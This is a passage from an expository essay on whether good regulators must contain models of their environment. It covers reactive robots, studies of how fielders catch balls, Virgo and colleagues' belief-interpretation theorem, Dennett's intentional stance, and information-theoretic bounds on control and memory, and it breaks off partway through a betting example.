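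### Robots that use the world as their model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots on similar principles. Earlier mobile robots typically built a map from sensor data, planned a route on it and then moved. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), Brooks argued that it was better to "use the world as its own model". His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control running at once, none of which built a map. One steered the robot away from obstacles, another made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places.

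A later robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between the fingers. The parts did not share a plan. If a person put a can in the hand, the robot took it away as if it had found the can on a desk.

Both robots needed the things that mattered to be within reach of their sensors. Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, wanted a robot that could return to a place on request. She built Toto, which spread its data over many small processes but still stored a map of landmarks and the connections between them.

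A designer might build a model into a robot without noticing. Randall Beer avoided this by letting simulated evolution set the connections in an agent's small neural network. In his 2003 study, the agent had seven distance sensors and moved left and right beneath falling shapes, and it had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It first centred itself under the object, then swept back and forth across it, and finally stayed or moved away. When Beer swapped one shape for the other partway down, the effect depended on how far the object had fallen, and there was no single moment at which the agent decided. Beer doubted that it was useful to call any state of the network a representation of a circle.

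States that are hard to interpret can still be informative, however. In 2013, Lars Marstaller, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami evolved agents for a similar task, with a blind spot so that a good agent needed some memory. They measured how much information an agent's internal states carried about the falling block beyond what its sensors were registering at the time. This amount rose as the agents evolved to perform better. This information is in the agent and not just in its history, although it may amount to much less than a model of how blocks fall.

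### How a fielder catches a ball

Kennaway finds Conant and Ashby's pheasant hunter an obscure example, because nobody knows how people do such things, and suggests looking instead at an automatic anti-aircraft gun, which anyone can open to see whether it contains a model. Psychologists can't inspect a person this way, but they have run experiments on a closely related skill, catching a fly ball.

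*Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes the traditional explanation of how a fielder catches a ball. The fielder sees the ball's initial speed, direction and angle, runs an internal simulation of its flight, and goes to where it will land. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed that there was an easier way to catch it.

Suppose a ball stays in the air for T seconds, travels horizontally at speed v and meets no air resistance. After t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t). A fielder standing where it will land is at a horizontal distance of v(T − t) from the ball. The tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up is the height divided by this distance. The (T − t) cancels, leaving gt/(2v), so the tangent rises at a constant rate. The same is true for a fielder who runs towards the ball at a constant speed w and arrives just in time, with v + w in place of v.

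Here are the numbers for a ball that travels at 20 metres per second and lands 80 metres away after four seconds.

| Fielder | Tangent after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| stands at 80 m, where the ball lands | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| stands at 90 m, too far back | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| stands at 70 m, too far forward | 0.29 | 0.65 | 1.47 |
| starts at 90 m and runs in at 2.5 m/s | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

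A ball will land in front of the fielder if the rise of its image is slowing down, and will go overhead if the rise is speeding up. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives this as the basis of a control rule in which the fielder runs so as to cancel any acceleration in the image. The fielder does not need to know the ball's speed or distance, the strength of gravity or the landing place. The rule is error feedback, with the image's acceleration as the error.

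*Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* lists several studies in which people running to catch a ball kept this acceleration close to zero. But anyone who runs smoothly to the right place will keep it close to zero, however they decide where to run. To test whether the image controls the running, experimenters have to change the image during the ball's flight, which they can do in virtual reality.

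McLeod, Reed and colleagues, in *How soccer players head the ball*, had two experienced amateur players try to head 480 virtual balls each. Half the balls flew normally. The others left their curved path 1.25 to 1.75 seconds after launch and flew in a straight line to the same place, arriving at the same time, so a player who carried on as before would have met the ball. But on the straight path the player's angle of gaze stopped rising, and someone following the visual rule should respond by accelerating forwards. Both players did so about 300 milliseconds after the change. They ended up 14.5 cm further forward on average, and their success rates fell, one from 75% to 66% and the other from 74% to 57%.

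This is good evidence that players keep using what they see throughout the flight. It rules out the idea that a fielder calculates the landing place once and then runs there. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a fielder keeps recalculating, because the altered ball began to drop faster than a normal one, and anyone who assumed ordinary gravity would expect it to land short. McLeod and colleagues also found that the players steered the rate of change back towards the value it would have had on a normal flight, and inferred that the players remembered the expected pattern.

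Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren tested twelve college baseball and softball players, who wore headsets and chased virtual balls around a room 40 feet square. Brown University (2010) reports that some of the balls flew along physically impossible paths, so that three theories would predict different running. The players moved as the acceleration rule predicts, not as if they were calculating the trajectory or keeping the ball's image on a straight line. The Los Angeles Times' *Mystified by the ability to catch a fly ball* (2010) quotes the researchers' conclusion that vision guides the running "without requiring an internal model of the ball's trajectory".

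### Evidence that people also predict

More recent work makes that conclusion look too strong. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) made gravity in a virtual world normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. They analysed data from eleven people, each of whom faced 900 balls. Every ball started 40 metres away, disappeared for the last tenth of its flight and came down three metres from the person's starting point.

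They compared the visual rule with a model in which the fielder keeps estimating the time left as

2sγ′/(gθ cos γ),

where s is the ball's real diameter, θ is the angle it takes up in the eye, γ is the angle of gaze and γ′ is the rate at which γ is rising. Someone who assumes gravity is weaker than it really is will think there is more time left than there is. Under strong gravity, people's paths curved further away from the ball, as this model predicts and the visual rule does not. The predictive model accounted for 98% of the variation in running speed in both directions, and the visual rule for 94% sideways and 96% in depth. Giving the visual rule extra adjustable terms didn't let it reproduce the paths.

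The best fit gave Earth's gravity a weight of 0.19 and the simulated gravity the rest. With that weight, a runner in 10% stronger gravity would overestimate the remaining time by only about 2%. People gave Earth's gravity more weight, around 0.5, when judging when the hidden ball would arrive. Under normal gravity the two accounts are almost indistinguishable, so the earlier results fit both. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards the view that the brain needn't store gravity as an internal belief, since the changing image contains information about it.

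Other experiments support the same conclusion. In *Catching What We Can't See*, people used a computer mouse to intercept balls that sometimes disappeared from view. When the experimenters switched gravity off, people underestimated how long a ball would take, as if they still expected it to fall. They also used feedback while the ball was visible. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that the visual rule also doesn't explain how people judge whether a ball is worth chasing.

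A simulation shows why this dispute has been hard to settle. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, programmed a catcher with an internal model of the ball's flight, noisy vision and a reaction delay. At every step it estimated where the ball was and planned the movements most likely to catch it with little effort. Its running matched all four main visual rules that psychologists had proposed. As Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) point out in *Computational elements of natural vision*, it did this without measuring or representing any of the angles in those rules. So a fielder whose movements fit a rule may not be using it. The simulation doesn't show that people plan, either, because its programmers built the internal model into it.

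The simulated catcher reacted to the ball when it could watch the whole flight and its predictions were unreliable. It relied more on prediction when its reaction delay was long compared with the flight time. If the ball was too fast to catch while running backwards, the catcher turned away and ran, as Willie Mays did in the 1954 World Series. A fielder who has turned away can't follow a rule that depends on watching the ball.

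So people probably do use some prediction. The sceptics' argument still holds, because it requires only one way of catching a ball without calculating its path, and Chapman described one.

### Did somebody else hold the model?

Many people reply that the designer of a thermostat did the modelling in advance. In the comments on *Without models*, one reader compared a thermostat to a person who repeats a decision they reasoned out long ago, and said the reasoning still explains the success. Kennaway answered that once the device exists, its operation is "screened off" from the thinking behind it. A thermostat that came together by accident, with the same parts in the same places, would control a room's temperature just as well.

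The thermostat's rule does depend on the fact that the heater warms the room. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the designer could work out what would go wrong, but the thermostat would keep switching the cooler on whenever the room was cold. The designer knew that the heater warms the room and chose the wiring accordingly, but no part of the device represents that fact.

The designer reply is better as an explanation of why working controllers exist. Most possible arrangements of sensors and switches control nothing, so some process had to pick out one that does. That process need not involve a model either. Natural selection keeps the variants that survive without predicting which ones will, and Beer's agent came from a simple version of the same process.

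Another reader proposed, much as Ruffini later did, that a controller has a model whenever it shares information with its surroundings. A thermostat meets this definition because it has a temperature sensor, but a wall thermometer also meets it and controls nothing. Kennaway therefore thinks such a definition can't explain control.

The reply based on integrators is harder to dismiss. An integrator has a built-in assumption that the disturbance is constant, and its running total settles in proportion to the disturbance, so a quantity inside the controller matches something outside and determines the output. Kennaway says that the engineer has a model and the integrating controller does not. That seems too strong, because this match is in the controller itself. The match is still narrow, because the assumption of constancy is fixed in the wiring and the controller cannot revise it in response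 to error. If the disturbance grows by 0.1 per unit of time, the integrator leaves an error of 0.025 for as long as the growth continues.

### Where reacting is not enough

A cruise control, a governor and Herbert show that good control doesn't always need a rich model, one that the controller uses to work out what would happen. "Good" here means good enough for the job, since the cruise control and the governor both leave small errors. But in all three cases, errors show up quickly, the sensors detect what matters, and the task stays the same.

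Delay is the mildest difficulty. If the temperature reading in the heated room arrives more than about 0.26 time units late, the integrator's corrections come at the wrong moments and the temperature swings grow instead of fading. An engineer can either make the controller respond more gently, which slows regulation, or use a Smith predictor, which compensates for the delay by simulating the plant inside the controller. Kennaway agrees that a Smith predictor contains a model.

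Hidden states are harder for a purely reactive controller to handle. Herbert could pick up a can in front of it but could not go back for one it had passed in another room. Gentler reactions would not have helped, because it would have needed to store something about the can, as Toto stored landmarks.

A thermostat also can't handle a new goal. If the occupants want the room warm by seven at the lowest cost, a rule for switching at 20 and 21 °C doesn't determine when the heating should start. Someone can add a timer for that request and another device for the next one. But an agent that has to meet many such requests, including ones its designer didn't foresee, needs a way to work out new rules itself.

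## Interpreters: every good regulator can be read as holding beliefs

Artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, has produced many agents like Beer's, which do a task well with no apparent internal model. Virgo and colleagues saw these agents as a challenge to Conant and Ashby. At a conference in October 2025, they presented a theorem that an observer can interpret any good regulator, including these agents, as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses.

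They get this generality by asking whether a regulator *has* a model in this sense, whereas Conant and Ashby asked whether it *is* one. The idea of assigning beliefs to a machine's internal states comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), which used probabilities. In one of its examples, an observer interprets a machine as working out which of two biases a coin has. Suppose, for instance, that a counter goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails. An observer can take a count of n to mean odds of 2ⁿ to 1 that the coin lands heads two times in three rather than one time in three. Each head raises the count by one and, by Bayes' rule, doubles those odds, so the interpretation stays consistent. But the observer could equally take the biases to be three in four and one in four, and the same count to mean odds of 3ⁿ to 1. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting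 systems as solving POMDPs*, point out that a system's dynamics limit how an observer can interpret it, though the counter's dynamics still allow more than one interpretation.

### Two machines joined together

The 2025 theorem represents a belief as a set of states that the environment might be in, without assigning them probabilities. Someone who believes {2, 3} thinks the state is 2 or 3 and has no view about which is more likely. The theorem also assumes that time passes in discrete steps and that nothing happens by chance.

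Let s be the state of the environment and r the agent's output, as before. The agent also has an internal state m and receives a sensor reading o. Three things happen in each step:

- The agent produces an output that depends on its internal state, r = act(m).
- The environment moves to a new state and produces a reading, (s′, o) = env(s, r).
- The agent moves to a new internal state, m′ = next(m, o).

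Together the two machines form a single system whose state is the pair (m, s), and each pair leads to exactly one next pair.

The observer then picks a good set G, which contains the pairs that count as success. G can concern the environment, as with a room's temperature, or the agent itself, as with an animal's body temperature.

A regulating set V is a nonempty set of pairs that lies inside G and is closed under the dynamics, meaning that every pair in V leads to a pair in V. If the agent and environment start in V, they therefore stay in G forever. Virgo and colleagues call an agent a good regulator if it has at least one regulating set. This standard is lenient because regulation only has to work from some starting point, whereas Wonham required it to work from all of them, and because the agent need not make any difference to the outcome.

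### A thermostat with four good temperatures

Suppose a room's temperature is always a whole number, and temperatures from 1 to 4 are good. In each step, the temperature rises by 1 if the heater is on and falls by 1 if the heater is off. The thermostat then reads the new temperature and switches the heater on at 2 or below and off at 3 or above.

| Heater now | Temperature now | Next temperature | Heater next |
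|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 2 | on |
| on | 2 | 3 | off |
| on | 3 | 4 | off |
| on | 4 | 5, too hot | off |
| off | 4 | 3 | off |
| off | 3 | 2 | on |
| off | 2 | 1 | on |
| off | 1 | 0, too cold | on |

The pair (on, 2) leads to (off, 3), which leads back to (on, 2). These two pairs make up the smallest regulating set. The largest contains six pairs, leaving out only (on, 4) and (off, 1), which take the room out of the good range.

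The observer turns a regulating set into beliefs by listing the temperatures that the set pairs with each heater state. With the smallest set, "on" means the belief {2} and "off" means {3}. With the largest, "on" means {1, 2, 3} and "off" means {2, 3, 4}.

These beliefs also have to change correctly after each reading. When the heater is on, the largest belief set is {1, 2, 3}, and someone who believed this would expect the next temperature to be 2, 3 or 4. If the reading is 2, the heater stays on, and the belief {1, 2, 3} includes 2. If the reading is 3 or 4, the heater goes off, and the new belief {2, 3, 4} includes both. When the heater is off, the expected temperatures are 1, 2 and 3. A reading of 1 or 2 leads to the belief {1, 2, 3} and a reading of 3 leads to {2, 3, 4}, so the true temperature is always in the new belief.

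The new beliefs are vaguer than they need to be. After a reading of 3, a perfect reasoner would be sure that the temperature was 3, but the observer can assign only {2, 3, 4}. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, provided that it never rules out a state that the evidence leaves open. Writing B(m) for the belief assigned to m, they call B a consistent belief map if, for every m and o,

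{s′ : env(s, act(m)) = (s′, o) for some s in B(m)} ⊆ B(next(m, o)).

The left side is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the old belief, the action and the reading. The right side is the belief the observer assigns to the agent's new state.

With the smallest set, the heater neither forgets nor learns anything. If it is on and believes {2}, it can expect only a reading of 3, so the sensor just confirms that prediction.

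### Why the proof is short

The theorem starts with any sets V and G, and defines B(m) as all the states s for which (m, s) is in V. It states that V is a regulating set inside G if and only if B meets three conditions:

- B is a consistent belief map.
- At least one internal state has a belief that isn't empty.
- Every belief implies success, so that (m, s) is in G for every s in B(m).

The regulating set V can be drawn as a grid with a row for each state of the agent, a column for each state of the environment, and a tick for each pair in V. The belief B(m) is the set of environment states ticked in row m, so the belief map lists the same ticks as V, row by row.

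Each condition on V then becomes a condition on B. V is closed if every ticked cell leads to a ticked cell. Checking this one row at a time, with the cells in each row sorted by the reading they produce, gives exactly the formula for consistency. V is nonempty if some row has a tick, and it lies inside G if every row's ticks do.

The proof doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment, to run by itself when regulation is succeeding, or to be as simple as possible. The thermostat would have the same regulating sets if its sensor could report only "2 or less" or "3 or more". Virgo and colleagues expect the theorem to extend easily to environments with several possible next states, but find it less clear how to handle probabilities for those states.

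The theorem also covers agents that regulate only themselves. Suppose a lizard walks to the nearest shade whenever its body is too warm, and G concerns only the lizard's temperature. A warm lizard can satisfy G only if shade is within reach, so a regulating set can pair "warm" only with surroundings that have reachable shade. The observer therefore interprets the warm lizard as believing that shade is near, although G sets no condition on the surroundings. Virgo and colleagues see a possible link to enactivism, which holds that things have meaning for an organism because it needs to keep itself going.

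### What the observer has to choose

The thermostat has nine regulating sets, and each gives a different account of its beliefs. One assigns {1, 2} to "on" and {3, 4} to "off". This matches what most people would probably say, that the heater is on because the thermostat believes the room is cold. The theorem gives no reason to prefer this account to the other eight.

The choice is about which states the room and heater might have started in. After the first step, the heater is always on at 1 or 2 and off at 3 or 4. The pairs (on, 3) and (off, 2) can occur only at the beginning, for example if someone has just switched the heater by hand. An observer who allows for these pairs will attribute vaguer beliefs to the same device.

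An observer also has to decide where the agent ends and the environment begins, and what the agent is trying to do. Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to make these choices less dependent on the observer. Researchers could study every possible division, goal and regulating set together, or devise scores for ranking the choices. They could also follow the enactivists and treat an organism's survival as its basic goal.

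An observer must also choose what the beliefs are about. According to the theorem, an observer can always give a good regulator beliefs about its actual environment, but beliefs about some other environment may fit just as well. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) noticed this about thermostats long before the theorem. With a different sensor and a different device to switch, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore thought it too generous to credit a thermostat with beliefs about heat. He thought it could believe, at most, that something is too far one way or the other.

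### The doorstop and the detective

Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that designing a regulator has to begin with a model. Virgo and colleagues reject this conclusion for their own theorem, and use a doorstop to explain why. A doorstop has one internal state, so the grid has a single row, and its only belief is the whole of V. An observer can interpret the doorstop as reasoning that the door's state is in V, that any state in V leads to another state in V, and that it can therefore keep the same belief. V might be a very complicated set, but the belief never changes, and a designer doesn't need to think about V to make a doorstop.

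They contrast this with a detective who gathers evidence and rules out suspects until one is left. Suppose the suspects are the butler, the cook and the gardener. A train ticket shows that the cook was away, so the detective's belief shrinks from three suspects to two, and he or she visits the gardener instead of the cook. Here the beliefs depend on the detective's internal state, which depends on the evidence, which depends on what the detective did to find it. Virgo and colleagues call such an agent highly "intertwined" with its environment.

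They place many artificial life agents, including Beer's, somewhere between the doorstop and the detective. This reconciles their theorem with the sceptics' examples, since an agent with no apparent model may have a trivial one. However, they don't yet have a measure of how trivial a model is, and say only that much about triviality and intertwinedness remains to be worked out. Without such a measure, two people can both accept the theorem and still disagree about whether an agent has a model worth mentioning.

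### From being a model to having one

The same four researchers, Baltieri and colleagues, had already connected the two senses of "model" in their paper on the internal model principle. They count one machine as a model of another if it copies the other's changes step by step, as in Wonham's theorem, but they let one state of the model correspond to several states of the modelled machine.

A clock with only a minute hand is a model of the time of day in this sense. The hand is in the same place at 3.15, 4.15 and so on, and a minute later it has moved on by the same amount in every case. An observer can use this correspondence in reverse. If the hand is at a quarter past, the time must be one of 24 possibilities, and the observer can treat this set as the clock's belief. The belief changes as the hand moves. Baltieri and colleagues prove that this works for any model that runs by itself, so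 anything that is a model in the control theorist's sense also has a model in the observer's sense.

The resulting beliefs are limited in two ways. They don't depend on observations, because the internal model principle concerns a controller that runs by itself once the error is zero. Beliefs for different states also never overlap, just as no time of day is both a quarter past and twenty past. The thermostat with the beliefs {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} meets neither restriction, since its next state depends on the reading and its beliefs share two temperatures. Having a model is therefore the more general idea.

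Baltieri and colleagues don't take their result to show that the controller has a model among its parts. In their account, the model is the correspondence, which belongs to a designer's or theorist's description of the machines. They call such a model completely trivial when the modelled machine splits into the model and a remainder that don't affect each other. For example, a lamp that blinks on its own inside a heater is a model of the heater and lamp together by their definition, but it gives no information about the heater. Their definition of triviality covers only this extreme and doesn't rank less trivial models.

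### Does a belief reading show what a regulator knows?

If every good regulator can be read as holding beliefs, then reading a particular animal that way shows only that it regulates well. A biologist who has established that a lizard keeps its temperature within bounds could apply the theorem without examining the lizard's brain. This is a version of Thobani's complaint about triviality, and it is hard to avoid because, as the short proof shows, attributing the beliefs only restates that the regulator succeeds.

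The freedom to choose V makes this problem worse. Suppose high and low waves alternate on a beach, a stopwatch is running nearby, and the observer counts any wave as good. The observer can choose a regulating set that contains only the pairs that occur, such as (0 seconds, high), (1 second, low) and (2 seconds, high). The stopwatch can then be read as holding precise, correct beliefs about every wave, and these beliefs change constantly, although it has no sensor and affects nothing. So a belief that changes with the agent's state isn't enough to distinguish the detective from the doorstop.

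Always choosing the largest regulating set would help. The stopwatch could then show any time with any wave, so its belief would always be "high or low". Whenever the goal concerns only the environment and the agent has no effect on it, the largest set gives every state of the agent the same belief. Oddly, even a thermometer on the wall would have the same belief whatever it showed, although it carries information about the room. Virgo and colleagues mention the largest set as one option but don't give it special status.

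Virgo and colleagues answer the charge of arbitrariness by arguing that the patterns in a system's dynamics that permit an interpretation are a "real" property of the system. A thermostat with crossed wires supports them, because the wiring and the room constrain how an observer can interpret it. If a reading of 2 or less switches the heater off and 3 or more switches it on, the room leaves the good range from every starting point, so there is no regulating set. An observer can still interpret this thermostat as believing that the temperature might be anything at all, which is always consistent. But no observer can consistently interpret it as believing, truly or falsely, that this room will stay comfortable. If the same thermostat controls a cooler instead, such an interpretation becomes available again.

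They take the word "real" from Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), but Dennett asked for more than consistency. He describes a picture of 900 dots arranged in black and white bars, with some stray dots. Someone could transmit it by listing every dot, or by describing the bars and then listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list. By that standard, a belief reading has to shorten the description of what a system does. Saying that a detective suspects the gardener does this, because it lets an observer predict visits, phone calls and questions without knowing the detective's every movement. A list of the thermostat's beliefs would be about as long as its switching rule, and attributing a belief to the doorstop doesn't shorten its description at all.

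Dennett had made a similar point in *True Believers* with a lectern that supposedly believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already. Dennett held that anyone is free to treat an object as a believer, but that how well this predicts its behaviour is an objective matter. He also warned that even when talk of beliefs describes a pattern in a creature's behaviour well, this doesn't establish that there is a matching structure inside its head. The 2025 theorem doesn't establish this either. It assigns beliefs to internal states, but the belief map would be the same whether the thermostat's "on" state were a closed switch or a thought about the weather.

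An earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024), shows that requiring consistency can rule out very little. It considers only an agent's behaviour, and proves that every system can be interpreted as trying to make some event as likely as possible. If the behaviour involves no randomness, an observer can always suppose the agent believes that any other action would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever be a useful explanation, but admit that their framework doesn't determine which attributions are better. They suspect that limits on an agent's memory and other resources will matter.

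Even a sensible interpretation may not match what an agent has reason to think. In an example adapted from McGregor and colleagues, a machine's first attempt at a task succeeds nine times in ten, but the machine can't tell whether it did. Button A then produces another success if the first attempt worked, and button B produces a success if it failed. A machine that needs only one success should always press B, because a second success adds nothing. An observer who infers the machine's beliefs from this choice might conclude that it thinks the first attempt failed, which happens only one time in ten. The observer can avoid this conclusion by redescribing the goal so that only the first success counts, but the machine behaves the same way under both descriptions.

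People who study AI systems would also like to detect false beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a motorway as its destination, and suggests that mathematics might still provide definitions that could measure a system's goals and beliefs. The 2025 theorem doesn't provide these definitions, because it guarantees only beliefs that are true as long as regulation succeeds.

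Dennett's thermostat suggests what a better test might look like. A simple thermostat could control a tank or a train just as well as a room's heating. Dennett imagined giving it more ways to learn about the room, such as seeing the occupants shiver and hearing them complain, and more to do, such as choosing and buying its own fuel. With each addition, the device would work in fewer other places, and it would become harder to interpret its states as being about anything but heating a room.

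## When limited memory and varied tasks force a model

Ashby had earlier worked out what a regulator needs by counting the things it can do. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* he used "variety" for the number of different states something can be in, and argued that "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose eight kinds of weather can affect a room, and each produces a different temperature if the heater stays at one setting. A heater with two settings can produce any given temperature in at most two kinds of weather, one at each setting, so at least four different temperatures will occur however someone chooses the settings. The heater would need at least eight settings to hold the room at a single temperature.

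Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. If D is the disturbance and V is variety measured in bits, the version in Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* is

V(Z) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where K is the variety that passive buffering removes. Eight kinds of weather are three bits and two settings are one bit, which leaves two bits, or four temperatures. If thick walls halved the number of kinds of weather that made any difference indoors, K would be one bit and the minimum would drop to two temperatures.

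The law applies to a single choice. *E. coli* has only two actions, swimming straight and tumbling, but ten choices in a row give it 1,024 possible sequences. The law also does not address whether the regulator can choose well. A heater with eight settings and no sensor has all the variety it needs, but the room still ends up at eight different temperatures.

### A bit of information for a bit of control

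In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd found a limit on control that depends on what the regulator has measured. Their 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a second proof. They trace the idea to James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a "demon" that lowers the entropy of a gas by using information about its molecules.

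The limit uses mutual information, written I(S;R), which is the number of bits by which learning the regulator's output R reduces the entropy of the state S. It is zero for a blind regulator, whose output doesn't depend on the state. Let B be the largest drop in entropy that any blind regulator could achieve from any starting distribution. S is now the state before the regulator acts, and Z is the state afterwards. The theorem is

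H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;R).

A regulator needs at least one bit of information about the state for each bit of entropy it removes beyond what it could remove without observing the state.

Suppose a round tray can stop at four positions, numbered 0 to 3, and is equally likely to be at any of them, so its entropy is two bits. The regulator can only turn the tray by some number of positions, with 3 followed by 0. A blind regulator can't remove any entropy, so B is zero. Turning the tray by a fixed amount just renumbers the positions, and turning it by a random amount is no better.

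With a sensor that detects whether the tray is at position 0 or 1, or at position 2 or 3, the regulator can leave the tray alone in the first case and turn it by two positions in the second. The tray then always ends at 0 or 1, so one measured bit has removed one bit of entropy. A sensor that showed the exact position would supply two bits, and the regulator could always return the tray to 0. If the one-bit sensor were wrong one time in ten, it would supply only 0.53 bits, and the same rule would remove only that much entropy.

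The proof groups the starting states by how the regulator responds. Within the group where it chooses a particular response r, it acts just as a blind regulator that always chose r would, so the entropy of that group can't drop by more than B. Averaged over the groups, the entropy left after acting is at least H(S|R) − B, where H(S|R) is the average entropy of the starting state once R is known. Combining the groups can't lower the entropy below this average, so H(Z) is also at least H(S|R) − B. The result follows because I(S;R) is defined as H(S) − H(S|R).

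B covers every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one, because each group of states has its own distribution, and blind action may work much better on a group than on the whole. Suppose the tray starts at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a different mechanism sends it to 0 if the regulator names its position correctly and otherwise spins it to a random position. A blind regulator guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.55. A regulator that sees the position always gets the tray to 0, removing one bit of entropy with one bit of information. If B were calculated from this starting distribution alone, it would be −0.55, and the theorem would wrongly imply that the regulator could remove at most 0.45 bits.

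This makes the theorem less useful in some cases. If the tray has a lever that always sends it to 0, a blind regulator can remove two bits by pulling the lever, so B is two bits. The bound then doesn't imply that a regulator has any information, even one that never uses the lever and removes both bits by looking at the tray and turning it.

The same bound for expected utility would be uninformative, because B alone would already limit what a sighted regulator could achieve. A regulator's average gain can't exceed its gain from the most favourable pairing of starting state and response, and a blind regulator that started in that state and always gave that response would do at least as well. Entropy avoids this problem because a known starting state has no entropy to remove. Researchers have still moved beyond entropy in other ways. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021)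 credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending the analysis to convex cost functions, and itself applies information theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

### Why information isn't yet a model

The theorem improves on Conant and Ashby's because it gives a reason for a regulator to depend on the state. A heater that never comes on satisfies the 1970 definition of a model, but has zero bits of information about the room. The tray regulator needs at least one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, however "model" is defined.

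However, one bit is a very limited model. The tray regulator could be a wire from a sensor to a motor. It doesn't have to represent what would happen if the motor turned the tray three positions instead of two, or where the tray will be tomorrow. The bound covers a single step, so it doesn't require memory either.

A regulator can also have information without using it well. Suppose it measures whether the tray's position is odd and, if so, turns the tray by two positions. Its output carries one bit about the original position, but the tray still ends up at all four positions equally often, because the turn only swaps positions 1 and 3.

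Touchette and Lloyd give a more realistic example of a regulator that wastes information, which can be put in terms of a heated room. Suppose the room's temperature varies from evening to evening around the desired level, and both this variation and the thermometer's errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If the heating system corrects for the full deviation the thermometer shows, it cancels the room's variation but adds the thermometer's, so the temperature varies as much as before. If it corrects for only half of that deviation, the variance halves and the entropy drops by half a bit, which is all the information the reading contained about the temperature. The better system discounts each reading for the thermometer's unreliability, but it could do this with a fixed multiplier of one half that an engineer chose.

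### What an optimal policy reveals

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem concerns information about the state of the world at one moment. A world model also needs information about how each action changes the state. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much of this information an optimal policy contains. Their agent sees the state exactly and always takes the same action in the same state. Its rewards depend on the states it visits, and it tries to earn as much reward as possible over time. They prove that learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m is the number of actions.

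For example, suppose a room has four temperature bands and a heater has two settings. There are 2⁴ = 16 policies, so learning which one is optimal gives four bits of information about the room. The proof relies on symmetry. If a policy is best in one environment, then swapping the effects of the two settings in the coldest band creates an environment where the best policy is the same except that it uses the opposite setting in that band. Repeating this for other bands shows that each of the 16 policies is best in an equal share of all possible environments, apart from a negligible share with ties. Someone who starts with no idea how the room behaves and then learns which policy is optimal can therefore rule out fifteen-sixteenths of the possibilities.

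The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent adds up rewards over a fixed period, discounts later rewards or uses the long-run average. It depends on starting from a uniform distribution over environments, or at least one that stays the same when the actions are relabelled.

The policy's four bits show which setting is better in each band, but not by how much or what temperature will follow. A full description of the room would need 24 independent probabilities, three for each combination of band and setting, each with unlimited decimal places.

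The four bits are also informative only to someone who already knows that the policy is optimal. A person who set four switches by tossing coins would match the best policy one time in sixteen, and nobody could tell those settings from ones chosen after careful study of the room. Harwood and colleagues call their result a lower bound on an "implicit world model" and make no claim about what form the model takes inside the agent.

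### Remembering before knowing the task

Wentworth thought that a regulator would need something closer to a model if it had to decide what to remember before it knew its task. His 2021 theorem, the main result of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, replaces the single decision of the 1970 paper with two stages. The regulator first receives data X, which is evidence about the system's state S, and stores a summary M. Later it receives another input Y, which determines the task. It can no longer access X, so its output R can depend only on M and Y. The outcome Z depends on the state, the output and the task.

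The theorem needs four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- The data arrive before the task, so the regulator has to keep something from them until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as it can without making any decision worse.
- The tasks are varied enough. If two possible values of X lead to different posteriors over S, there is at least one task for which the best response differs.

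Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the posterior. Two values of X produce the same value of M if and only if they lead to the same posterior.

To prove this, suppose two values of X lead to the same posterior. As in Wentworth's simpler repair of the 1970 theorem, they then call for the same response to each task. Storing the difference between them would take up memory without improving any decision, and the third condition rules that out. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that there is only one best strategy. If there are several, the regulator can save memory by choosing the same one in both cases.)

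Now suppose two values of X lead to different posteriors. By the fourth condition, some task calls for a different response in each case. If the regulator stored both values as the same memory, it would have the same information for that task, so it would respond the same way and do worse than it could have in at least one case. An optimal regulator must therefore store them differently.

### Betting on rain

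Suppose a betting program receives a forecast every morning. The forecast gives the probability of rain the next day as 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.9, each equally often, and these probabilities are accurate. In the evening, when the program no longer has the forecast, someone offers it a ticket that pays €1 if it rains the next day. Buying is worthwhile if the probability of rain is higher than the ticket's price in euros.

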